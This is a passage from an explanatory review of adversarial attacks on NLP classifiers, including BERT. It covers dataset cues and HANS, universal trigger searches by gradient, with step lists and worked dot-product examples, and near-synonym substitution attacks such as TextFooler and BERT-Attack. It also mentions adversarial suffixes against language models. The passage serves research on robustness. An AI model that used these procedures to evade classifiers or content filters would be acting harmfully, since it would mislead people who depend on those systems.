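Niven and Kao's mirrored dataset is much better evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly one of the two items right. When they trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the mirrored ones, its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%. They report that all the models they tested fell to chance.

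A model that had learned how the claim, reason and warrant fit together should have changed its answer when the claim changed. BERT's results on the ordinary test are therefore almost no evidence of whether it understood the arguments. They also don't rule out that BERT could have learned the task from better data or more of it. Habernal and colleagues had earlier added arguments for the opposite claims to the training data of simpler networks, which then did no better than guessing. They suspected that the networks could not detect the small difference between a claim and its negation.

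### Overlapping words as a cue

Some cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot find them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied one such cue, word overlap. A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. It correctly infers "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but also wrongly infers it from "The actor was paid by the judge".

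Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to adopt the overlap rule, because 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is followed by "I care". A model could classify those correctly by predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

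McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set in which the heuristic is right half the time. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the heuristic. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't find the answer from the plausibility of the hypothesis.

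BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, where the only labels are entailment and non-entailment and guessing gives 50%, it scored as follows:

| Heuristic | Accuracy where the heuristic is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Three older models scored between 1% and 11% on examples where the heuristics were wrong. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. The difficulty of the sentences therefore can't explain why the models nearly always answered "entailment".

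The results within each group are less uniform. BERT got every example wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". On some sentences with "and", it got 39% right. Other research had found that the same version of BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, which did too little to train the model to use that ability.

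To test this explanation, they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples. BERT then scored about 100% on every part of HANS and no worse than before on MultiNLI. But when they left some sentence types out of the added data, the results on those types were mixed. BERT handled adverbs such as "probably" correctly without having seen them in the added examples. But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses, possibly because the passive sentences left in the added data were all non-entailments and BERT had learned to use the passive as a new cue.

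### How many correct answers depend on a cue

The HANS results show that relying on a cue can lead models to wrong answers, but they don't measure how many correct answers on ordinary data depend on one. Gururangan and colleagues approached this question by dividing SNLI's test set into easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones. Three models that read both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones.

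Gururangan and colleagues concluded that these models rely heavily on artifacts, partly because most of the models' correct answers were on easy examples. But two thirds of the test set was easy, so even a perfect model would get most of its correct answers there. A model may also reach an answer that agrees with a cue by properly comparing the sentences. The drop in accuracy on hard examples is better evidence, although some of them may be hard for other reasons, such as an ambiguous premise.

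Liu and colleagues used a stricter definition of easy and hard examples. They searched SNLI's training set for words and short word patterns that appeared with one label more than 80% of the time. A test example containing such patterns counted as easy if all of them pointed to the correct label and hard if all of them pointed to a wrong one. BERT scored 98.2% on the easy examples and 71.2% on the hard ones. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more extensive pretraining, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. A model that always followed these patterns would get every hard example wrong, so both models must have used other information for most of their answers on the hard examples. BERT's 27-point gap suggests that the patterns still influenced many predictions.

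Copies of the same model can also differ in how much they rely on a cue. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, and from 0% to 66% on those that swap the subject and object. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies, one that made some use of syntax and one that treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

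## One trigger word for every input, 2019 to 2020

If a classifier learns to associate a word with the label it usually accompanied, that word should influence the prediction for any text that contains it. In 2019, two research groups searched for triggers, which are words or fixed sequences of words that change a classifier's prediction on most texts in a dataset. DeepWordBug and HotFlip must find new edits for each text, but an attacker needs to find a trigger only once. Anyone can then add it to a text without access to the classifier.

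### How the search works

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined the best trigger as the one with the lowest expected loss for the label the attacker wants:

best trigger = arg min over *t* of E[*J*(*ỹ*, *F*(*t* ⊕ *x*))]

Here *t* ⊕ *x* is the text *x* with the trigger *t* in front of it, and *ỹ* is the attacker's target label. The loss *J* is small when the classifier *F* gives *ỹ* a high probability. E is the average over all the texts under attack, such as all positive reviews.

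A vocabulary of 28,000 words allows about 22 trillion three-word triggers, far too many to test. Wallace and colleagues therefore adapted HotFlip's gradient estimate, which predicts the effect of replacing one token with another:

1. Start with a neutral trigger, such as "the the the", and put it in front of a batch of texts.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger word's vector and average it over the batch.
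3. For every word in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if that word took the current word's place.
4. Run the most promising candidates through the classifier and keep the one with the lowest loss on the batch.
5. Repeat until the trigger stops improving.

The estimate in the third step is a dot product. If **e** is the current word's vector, **e**′ the candidate's vector and **g** the average gradient, the estimated change in the loss is (**e**′ − **e**) · **g**. Suppose, with invented two-number vectors, that the current word is "the" and **g** is (−2, 1):

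| Word | Vector | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 |
| of | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1 × −2) + (−0.1 × 1) = −0.3 |
| cats | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8 × −2) + (−0.1 × 1) = −1.7 |
| joyously | (−0.5, 0.6) | (−0.6 × −2) + (0.4 × 1) = +1.6 |

"Cats" has the largest estimated fall, so it ranks first among the candidates. Averaging the gradient over texts makes the trigger universal, because a word that helps the attack on one text and hurts it on another gets a low score.

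The fourth step matters because the estimate is unreliable for large changes. Wallace and colleagues tested 20 candidates per position on film reviews and 40 on SNLI, and found that testing more candidates greatly improved the triggers. Keeping several partial triggers at once, as in HotFlip's beam search, made little difference for classification. Starting the search from different words led to triggers with a similar loss, so a classifier has many effective triggers.

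Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used a simpler update. They start with random words, move each word's vector along the gradient, and then switch to the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. The size of the move can change which word is chosen. In the example, subtracting 0.05 times the gradient from the vector for "the" gives (0.2, 0.15), which is closest in direction to "of", while subtracting the whole gradient gives (2.1, −0.8), which is closest to "cats". Wallace and colleagues tried a similar method and found that it converged more slowly than ranking the whole vocabulary by dot product.

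### Three words in front of a film review

Adding a word like "amazing" may change what a review says, so a search that could use such words would be pointless for sentiment. Wallace and colleagues therefore excluded every word in a published list of sentiment words. They attacked an LSTM that read SST sentences in both directions.

To make positive reviews look negative, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". With these three words in front, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, it returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with one added word and 13% with ten.

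Nobody asked readers to label these reviews, but "zoning tapping fiennes" seems very unlikely to turn praise into criticism. But a reader would notice the three words at once, so the attack works only where no one reads the text first or where odd wording wouldn't seem suspicious.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier that used ELMo, a pretrained network that builds word vectors from letters and context. This time they searched for characters instead of words. The string "u^{b" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" reduced it on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. These strings almost certainly never occurred in the training reviews, so they can't have been label cues. They are more like misspellings, because the network computed vectors for them without having learned anything about them.

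### One word in front of a hypothesis

On SNLI, a single word was enough. Wallace and colleagues put it in front of the hypothesis and chose it with the averaged gradients of two networks, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Decomposable Attention model (DA). They kept a third model, DA with ELMo vectors, out of the search to test whether the triggers would transfer. The table gives each model's accuracy for a selection of the words:

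| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo (not used in search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| | sleeping | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |
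| | inspiring | 78.0% | 65.8% | 70.6% |

Adding "nobody" to the front of the entailed hypotheses raised the share that DA labelled as contradictions from 1.96% to 99.43%. The model not used in the search was just as vulnerable on entailment, where the five most effective words lowered its accuracy by an average of 90 points.

Misspellings transferred between models because many models turned them into the same unknown token. The transfer of trigger words needs a different explanation. These three models had all learned from SNLI, so a word that predicts a label in SNLI could mislead all of them. The test was not very demanding, however, because the third model had the same architecture as one of the two used in the search.

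Some of these words may also change the correct label. "Joyously" is the kind of detail that SNLI's workers added to make a hypothesis neutral. If a caption only mentions a man playing a guitar, "joyously a man plays a guitar" no longer follows from it, and a classifier that switches from entailment to neutral is arguably right. "Nobody" is also ambiguous, since a reader could take "nobody a man plays a guitar" as a garbled denial. A label change caused by a word like "championship" is better evidence of an error, because the word is harder to read as part of the sentence.

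Negation is a recurring problem with triggers. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a search for triggers against a fact-checking classifier. Eight of the 18 strongest were words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". The triggers became less effective when the search also had to preserve the claim's original label, so part of a trigger's measured success can come from changing the claim's meaning.

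### Are the triggers label cues?

To test the connection, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, using the same formula and smoothing as Gururangan and colleagues. They then looked up where the triggers stood in the ranking for the target label:

| Target label | Triggers above the 95th percentile | Examples, with percentile |
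|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | nobody (100.0), cats (99.99), aliens (99.36) |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | winning (100.0), vacation (99.99), adoptive (27.23) |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | least (99.99), near (99.95), conspicuous (22.10) |

The search used only the models' gradients, not PMI, so it had no built-in preference for these words. "Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset. The match is weakest for entailment, the label the triggers were worst at producing.

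This is still only a correlation, and a gradient search might favour such words for another reason, for example because the models have learned more about them. Wallace and colleagues therefore also skipped the search, took words with the highest PMI for contradiction straight from the dataset, and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked", so counting words in the training data was almost as effective as searching with full access to the model.

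"Tv" is the most convincing of the three. "No" could reasonably turn an entailment into a contradiction, but "tv" is not a negation. It predicts contradiction in SNLI probably because workers who needed a false statement about an outdoor scene often wrote that people were watching television.

However, Wallace and colleagues don't report what happens when the added word has a low PMI, so the test has no control. Any unrelated word may lower accuracy on entailment, because everything in an entailed hypothesis has to follow from the premise. The trigger study from 2026 provides a partial control. Its hand-picked word, "spaghetti", lowered accuracy on entailment from 91.0% to 19.6%, which still left many more correct answers than "tv" did. Part of the drop with "tv" may therefore come from adding almost any unrelated word, and the rest from the cue.

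### Why contradictions resisted

The five best trigger words lowered accuracy on contradictions by an average of only 8 points for ESIM, 18 for DA and 19 for DA with ELMo. Wallace and colleagues suspect the drops were small because the models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share words. A trigger is the same for every example, so it can't be tailored to increase the overlap with a particular premise.

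DA's predictions fit this account. Before the attack, DA labelled 5.1% of the contradictions as entailment and 10% as neutral. With the triggers, it labelled between 0.03% and 2.9% as entailment and between 29% and 36% as neutral. One would expect this drop in entailment if the added word reduced the proportion of words that the two sentences have in common.

Few contradictions became neutral, which overlap doesn't explain. A likely reason is that a trigger only adds words. If a hypothesis already contains "sleeping" or "nobody", that word remains and still pushes the classifier towards "contradiction". Entailed hypotheses seldom contain such strong cues to their label.

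Longer triggers can overcome some of this resistance. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran Wallace and colleagues' search against ESIM with five words instead of one. It found "mammals tall beings interact near", which reduced accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 13.4%. Several of these words are general terms like those that workers used for entailment, and "near" was among the strongest entailment cues in Wallace and colleagues' ranking. Song and colleagues don't report which wrong label the model chose, so it's unclear whether the trigger made it predict entailment. With eight words, the search reduced accuracy only to 23.0%. Adding words can't make the best possible trigger much weaker, so the search must have missed better eight-word triggers.

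### Where cues explain less

There is no comparable evidence for film reviews. Wallace and colleagues don't report PMI values for their sentiment triggers, and they didn't test whether strong cues from the reviews would work without a search. "Comedy" may well be a cue, because it was among the most frequent words in SST's positive training reviews. But Song and colleagues calculated that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occurred 14 times on average in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews. Even if most of those 14 occurrences were in negative reviews, that could be due to chance. The model may have learned this coincidence, or the words' pretrained vectors may lie in a direction that the model associates with negative reviews.

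Wallace and colleagues had clearer evidence that cues were not the whole explanation in reading comprehension. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by marking a passage in a paragraph. Their triggers included a wrong answer, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where", surrounded by words that the search had chosen. They counted a success only when the model marked exactly that answer:

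| Question | Wrong answer alone | With high-PMI words around it | With words from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

For the middle column, Wallace and colleagues found the words that most typically appear within four words of the answers to each kind of question. They made 20 random combinations of these words and reported the best one, which was still only slightly better than the answer alone for "when" and "where" questions. Some words in the successful triggers weren't cues. For example, "how" appears in the triggers for "who" questions but never occurs in the four words before the answer to a "who" question in SQuAD.

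The model relied on the type of answer. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on all the "who", "when" and "where" questions. The model evidently favored places as answers to "where" questions, and the trigger contained one in a convenient position. A list of individual words can't capture this pattern, which depends on how the question and the paragraph fit together. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the trigger lowered the average success rate for all four kinds of question tested.

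### Technical words in the news

Behjati and colleagues tested triggers on topic classification, where it is easier to justify relying on label cues, because a word such as "astrobiology" is a good reason to file an article under science and technology. In their main attack, they put the trigger words at the beginning of AG News items and counted any wrong label as a success.

| Added words | LSTM, one direction | LSTM, both directions |
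|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% |

The headline drop in accuracy, from 93% to 50% with the single word "abandonware", applies only to the LSTM that read in one direction. The drop also depended on position, since a single word at the end of the text left accuracy at 88.7%. With three or more words, both models were highly vulnerable. Accuracy stopped falling at about 25% because the classifier was then assigning nearly every text to the same topic, and the four topics were equally common.

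That topic was always science and technology. When Behjati and colleagues chose the target themselves, one word aimed at science and technology reduced accuracy to 55.7%, while one word aimed at any of the other three topics left it between 79% and 85%. They suggest that technical terms are unusually effective because they rarely occur in other kinds of news. This is the label-cue explanation again, and triggers such as "exobiology", "cypherpunk" and "virtualisation" fit it well. But Behjati and colleagues didn't check how often the words appear in the training data.

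The news classifier experiments included a control that the SNLI experiments lacked. Five random words from the vocabulary reduced the classifier's accuracy by only about 5%. Most words are therefore harmless to a news classifier, and the search found exceptions.

### Triggers that read more naturally

A string such as "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot, even for a program that only counts rare words. Song and colleagues tried to find triggers that look like ordinary English. They used a text generator, trained on a billion words of text, that turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. Their search adjusts these numbers instead of replacing words, using gradients of the classifier's loss computed back through the generator. The numbers must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, because larger changes make the phrases unnatural.

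Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and selected the phrase with the lowest value of *m*₁ + 0.05 × *m*₂, where *m*₁ is the classifier's accuracy under attack and *m*₂ measures how improbable the phrase is under GPT-2. The whole process took about two minutes for film reviews and 27 minutes for SNLI on one graphics processor.

The next table compares three-word triggers from this method with those from Wallace and colleagues' search. The last column gives the most damaging of 256 random word sequences:

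| Texts | No trigger | Natural phrase | Wallace and colleagues' search | Best of 256 random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.0% | 43.0% | 18.9% | 49.2% |
| SST, negative | 82.6% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.36% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5% | 2.5% | 0.06% | 17.4% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 54.6% | 47.2% | 61.5% |

Using natural phrases weakened the attack most on film reviews, where the classifier made about twice as many correct predictions as it did with the other triggers. With eight-word triggers, the gap was smaller for positive reviews, where accuracy was 27.0% with natural phrases and 15.5% with the others. Among 256 natural candidates, a phrase's fluency had almost no correlation with how much it lowered accuracy. The attack may therefore be weaker because the search is restricted to what the generator can write,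 not because the phrases are fluent.

Song and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a new trigger or an older one seemed more natural. The workers chose the new one 77.8% of the time when they saw only the triggers, and 61.2% of the time when each was attached to a real text. When workers judged single texts, they called 44.3% of those with the new triggers natural, compared with 22.8% of those with the older triggers and 83.1% of unaltered texts.

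The workers rated naturalness but didn't label the texts, so their ratings don't show whether the triggers changed the correct labels. One trigger for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", which has no bearing on a film's quality. But the best three-word trigger for entailed hypotheses was "he was jailed", a complete statement that hardly any SNLI caption supports. A reader who takes it seriously should no longer answer "entailment". The more meaningful a trigger is, the more likely it is to change the correct label, so many of the answers counted as wrong in the 0.06% accuracy figure probably weren't mistakes.

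Triggers designed for the LSTM also lowered BERT's accuracy, by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers designed on SST lowered the accuracy of an IMDB classifier by 18 to 29 points, so classifiers trained on different collections of film reviews share some weaknesses.

### How much the search contributes

The random sequences in Song and colleagues' table were nearly as effective on entailment as a gradient search, but each figure is for the best of 256 attempts, so a typical random sequence may be less effective. Since 256 three-word sequences contain 768 words, about eight strong cues would be expected to appear by chance even if only one word in a hundred were a strong cue. Random sequences were much less effective than the search on contradictions, where no single word lowered accuracy much. The best random five-word sequence left accuracy at 53.4%, compared with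 13.4% for the search.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, posted in May 2026, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues also used simple comparisons when they attacked SNLI with one added word. Their starting accuracies match, to two decimals, those of Song and colleagues' ESIM on the development set, so they probably attacked the same model. The results are for an older network, not the language models of 2026.

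| Correct label → intended label | No trigger | Hand-picked word | "Random" word | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment → contradiction | 91.0% | Except: 5.1% | sisters: 0.6% | mars: 0.1% |
| Entailment → neutral | 91.0% | spaghetti: 19.6% | zombie: 0.2% | joyously: 0.03% |
| Neutral → contradiction | 88.1% | except: 41.2% | no: 3.5% | cats: 2.6% |
| Neutral → entailment | 88.1% | because: 95.7% | rats: 10.4% | mars: 1.4% |
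| Contradiction → neutral | 79.5% | spaghetti: 89.7% | festival: 66.1% | joyously: 59.5% |
| Contradiction → entailment | 79.5% | because: 69.6% | talents: 66.7% | amusing: 66.1% |

(The paper prints 0.003% for "joyously" on entailment. With about 3,300 entailed hypotheses, one correct answer is already 0.03%, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

For several label pairs, the "random" words did nearly as well as those found by gradient search. But Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for these words too, using the model's outputs instead of its gradients. They sampled an unstated number of words from the vocabulary, measured the model's loss with each one in front of the texts, and selected by that loss. The comparison therefore suggests that good triggers for entailed or neutral hypotheses are common enough for an attacker to find by testing a sample of words, without gradients, but not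 that an arbitrary word would work.

Using hand-picked words is closer to a test without a search, though Arockiaraj and colleagues report the better of at most two options. The words worked well against entailment and poorly elsewhere. "Because" even raised accuracy on neutral hypotheses, as one would expect, since it predicts the neutral label in SNLI.

Arockiaraj and colleagues measured only how many examples kept their correct label, so their figures don't show that the attack produced the intended label. "Mars" is supposed to make the classifier label neutral hypotheses as entailments. But almost no entailed hypotheses kept their correct label when the same word was added, so it is very unlikely to have made neutral ones look entailed. The classifier probably labeled most of the neutral ones as contradictions.

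Their sentiment triggers are also less impressive than the drop in accuracy makes them look. The gradient search reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, but it was allowed to use sentiment words and chose "sucks lifeless lifeless". A reader who saw that in front of a favourable review could reasonably call the whole text negative or mixed. The same is true of the more grammatical phrases, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", that Arockiaraj and colleagues produced by filtering for parts of speech and for probability under GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, had excluded sentiment words for this reason.

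Researchers have since found triggers for language models used as classifiers without task-specific training. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (2025) reports that sequences of 4 to 10 tokens, added to the end of any input, lower accuracy across tasks, and that a sequence found on one model also works on others. In *FlipJev* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and Xiao reported that adding one short text per dataset changed a commercial model's decision on 43% of unseen documents, while adding a neutral note changed none.

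## Replacing words with near-synonyms, and whether the meaning survives, 2018 to 2023

A spelling checker looks for strings that are not words, so it does not catch an attacker who replaces "awful" with "horrific". TextBugger's results had already suggested this advantage, since a spelling checker undid few of its replacement words. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, explain that word replacement attracted more research than misspelling because misspellings often make a text look unnatural and are easy to defend against. But unlike a misspelling, which a reader still recognizes as the original word, a near-synonym may mean something else.

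The word-level version of HotFlip gave an early sign of the problem, because its strict rules allowed only 41 successful attacks on SST (2%). It accepted a replacement only if the new word's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. In one successful attack, a reviewer had called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and HotFlip changed "good" to "terrific". Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such cases were too rare to be much of a threat.

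Reported success rates for other attacks from the same period ranged from 70% to almost 100%. These attacks searched more widely than HotFlip but also allowed looser replacements.

### Searching through combinations of synonyms

Most of these attacks first list candidate replacements for each word and then search for a combination that changes the label. If ten words in a review each have eight candidates and can also stay unchanged, there are 9¹⁰ possible versions, or about 3.5 billion.

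Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 60 copies of the text and changes one word in each. To change a word, it finds up to eight neighbours in a table of word vectors, keeps the four with the highest language-model probability in that position, and picks the one that most raises the classifier's score for the label the attacker wants.

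To create the next generation, the algorithm picks pairs of texts, favouring those with higher scores for the intended label, and builds a new text from each pair by taking each word at random from one text or the other. It then changes another word in each new text and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts and so have similar vectors. Alzantot and colleagues instead used counter-fitted vectors, which are trained further to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

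The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that made the same kind of changes without breeding succeeded on 52%. In one review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" three times and replaced two other words, which turned the prediction from negative to positive. On SNLI, where the average hypothesis has only nine words, the success rate was 70%.

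The genetic search needs thousands of queries per review. A greedy search needs far fewer, but it can miss good combinations because the effect of one replacement may depend on the others. In an example from Liu, Lu and colleagues, a replacement raised the probability of the wrong label about 1.6 times as much when another word had already been changed as it did alone. Their algorithm can add new replacements and undo or exchange earlier ones, and it stops when no single step helps. It usually needed about a tenth as many queries as searches that maintain a population of texts, with equal or better success rates.

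### How TextFooler chooses a replacement

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a greedy attack that became a standard test for BERT. The attack is black-box but needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels.

TextFooler first ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the predicted label's score, as TextBugger does. If the label changes from *Y* to *Ȳ*, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score:

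*I*(*w*) = [*F_Y*(*X*) − *F_Y*(*X* without *w*)] + [*F_Ȳ*(*X* without *w*) − *F_Ȳ*(*X*)]

When there are two labels whose scores add up to 1, the two brackets are equal, so a word's importance score doubles if deleting it changes the label. This moves such words up the ranking. TextFooler then discards function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would often break the grammar.

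Starting with the most important word, the attack takes these steps:

1. Find the 50 words with the most similar counter-fitted vectors, and keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. Remove candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that converts sentences into vectors, to check that the text is still similar enough.
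4. Query the classifier with each candidate that passes.
5. If any candidates change the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop.
6. Otherwise, choose the candidate that lowers the original label's score most, and continue with the next word.

Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is awful and the plot is dull" a score of 0.90 for "negative", and "awful" is the most important word. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

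| Candidate | Word similarity | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | "Negative" score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.85 | yes | 0.96 | 0.88 | label unchanged |
| horrendous | 0.80 | yes | 0.94 | 0.46 | chosen |
| frightful | 0.74 | yes | 0.91 | 0.31 | changes the label, but less similar |
| awfully | 0.72 | no | – | – | removed in step 2 |
| abysmal | 0.66 | – | – | – | removed in step 1 |

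"Horrendous" and "frightful" both change the label. TextFooler selects "horrendous" because it changes the text less, although "frightful" lowers the "negative" score more. If neither word had changed the label, TextFooler would have kept whichever lowered that score more and moved on to "dull".

The paper describes step 3 as comparing the new text with the original, but in the pseudocode, step 3 compares the new text with the version from the previous step. Under the pseudocode's rule, a series of small changes could each pass the check and together produce a text very different from the original.

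### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues tested BERT on 1,000 examples from each dataset. The last column gives the average similarity between the original and altered texts, as measured by the sentence encoder:

| Texts | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
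| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.45 |

These figures correspond to attack success rates of 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. BERT was slightly more robust than older models. A word-level LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1% of the words changed.

The result on AG News is less impressive than the fall in accuracy suggests. The attack replaced nine or ten words in an average item of 43, and with a similarity of 0.57, it is unclear how much of the item's meaning survived. The similarity is even lower on SNLI, but Jin and colleagues warn that the encoder's scores are less stable for very short texts.

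Near-synonym attacks also transferred poorly between classifiers of film reviews. In tests by Jin and colleagues, two older networks still correctly classified 84% and 85% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. Many word-level models often convert a misspelling to the same unknown token, but a replacement word affects each model differently. Transfer was greater on SNLI, where the other models' accuracy fell to between 55% and 58%.

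Jin and colleagues connect their ranking step to Niven and Kao's finding that BERT relies on statistical cues. The connection is loose, because the importance score measures how much a word influences the prediction, whether or not it should. For example, "awful" would rank high even for a classifier that understood the review perfectly.

The ranking makes the attack more effective, though. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG News instead of 12.5%.

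### Letting a language model propose the words

A table of synonyms ignores context. "Show" and "testify" can be near-synonyms in a courtroom, but TextFooler also swapped them outside that context, producing "One man testify the ransom money to the other". *BERT-Attack* and *BAE*, both from April 2020, tried to avoid such errors by using BERT to suggest replacements.

BERT learned to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it can rank every word in its vocabulary by how well it fits a given position. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word to be replaced visible. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would rank "dog" just as highly. With "cat" visible, its suggestions should stay closer to the original meaning. One pass through the model supplies candidates for all positions, and the attack tries them starting with the most important words. If the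 tokenizer splits a word into subword tokens, the attack combines suggestions for the pieces and keeps the combinations that BERT ranks as most probable.

BERT-Attack was slightly more damaging than TextFooler on IMDB and AG News, and it changed fewer words:

| Texts | TextFooler: accuracy (words changed) | BERT-Attack: accuracy (words changed) | Queries per text, TextFooler / BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
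| IMDB | 13.6% (6.1%) | 11.4% (4.4%) | 1,134 / 454 |
| AG News | 12.5% (22.0%) | 10.6% (15.4%) | 357 / 213 |
| SNLI, hypothesis changed | 4.0% (18.5%) | 7.4% (12.4%) | 60 / 16 |

But a word that fits the context may not have the same meaning. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so Li, Ma and colleagues removed known antonyms from the candidates when they attacked sentiment classifiers. They acknowledge that the remaining candidates can still include antonyms or irrelevant words. In one of their examples, from MultiNLI, the hypothesis was that all the rooms have balconies. When the premise changed from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", the prediction changed from contradiction to neutral. A careful reader might choose neutral in both cases, since neither premise rules out the hypothesis.

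Li, Ma and colleagues also tested the importance ranking. On MultiNLI, replacing the most important words first reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9%. Replacing the least important words first still reduced it to 27.2%, although the attack had to change 15.0% of the words instead of 8.8%. Evidently, an attacker who chooses the replacements can greatly reduce accuracy even by changing words whose removal has little effect, which complicates the idea that BERT relies on only a few keywords.

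### Replacements are often rare or unseen words

A classifier may have learned nothing about a word even if it is spelled correctly. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in a classifier's training data. They examined the genetic attack and probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which takes synonyms from WordNet and ranks them by both their effect and the importance of the original word. For comparison, they replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms.

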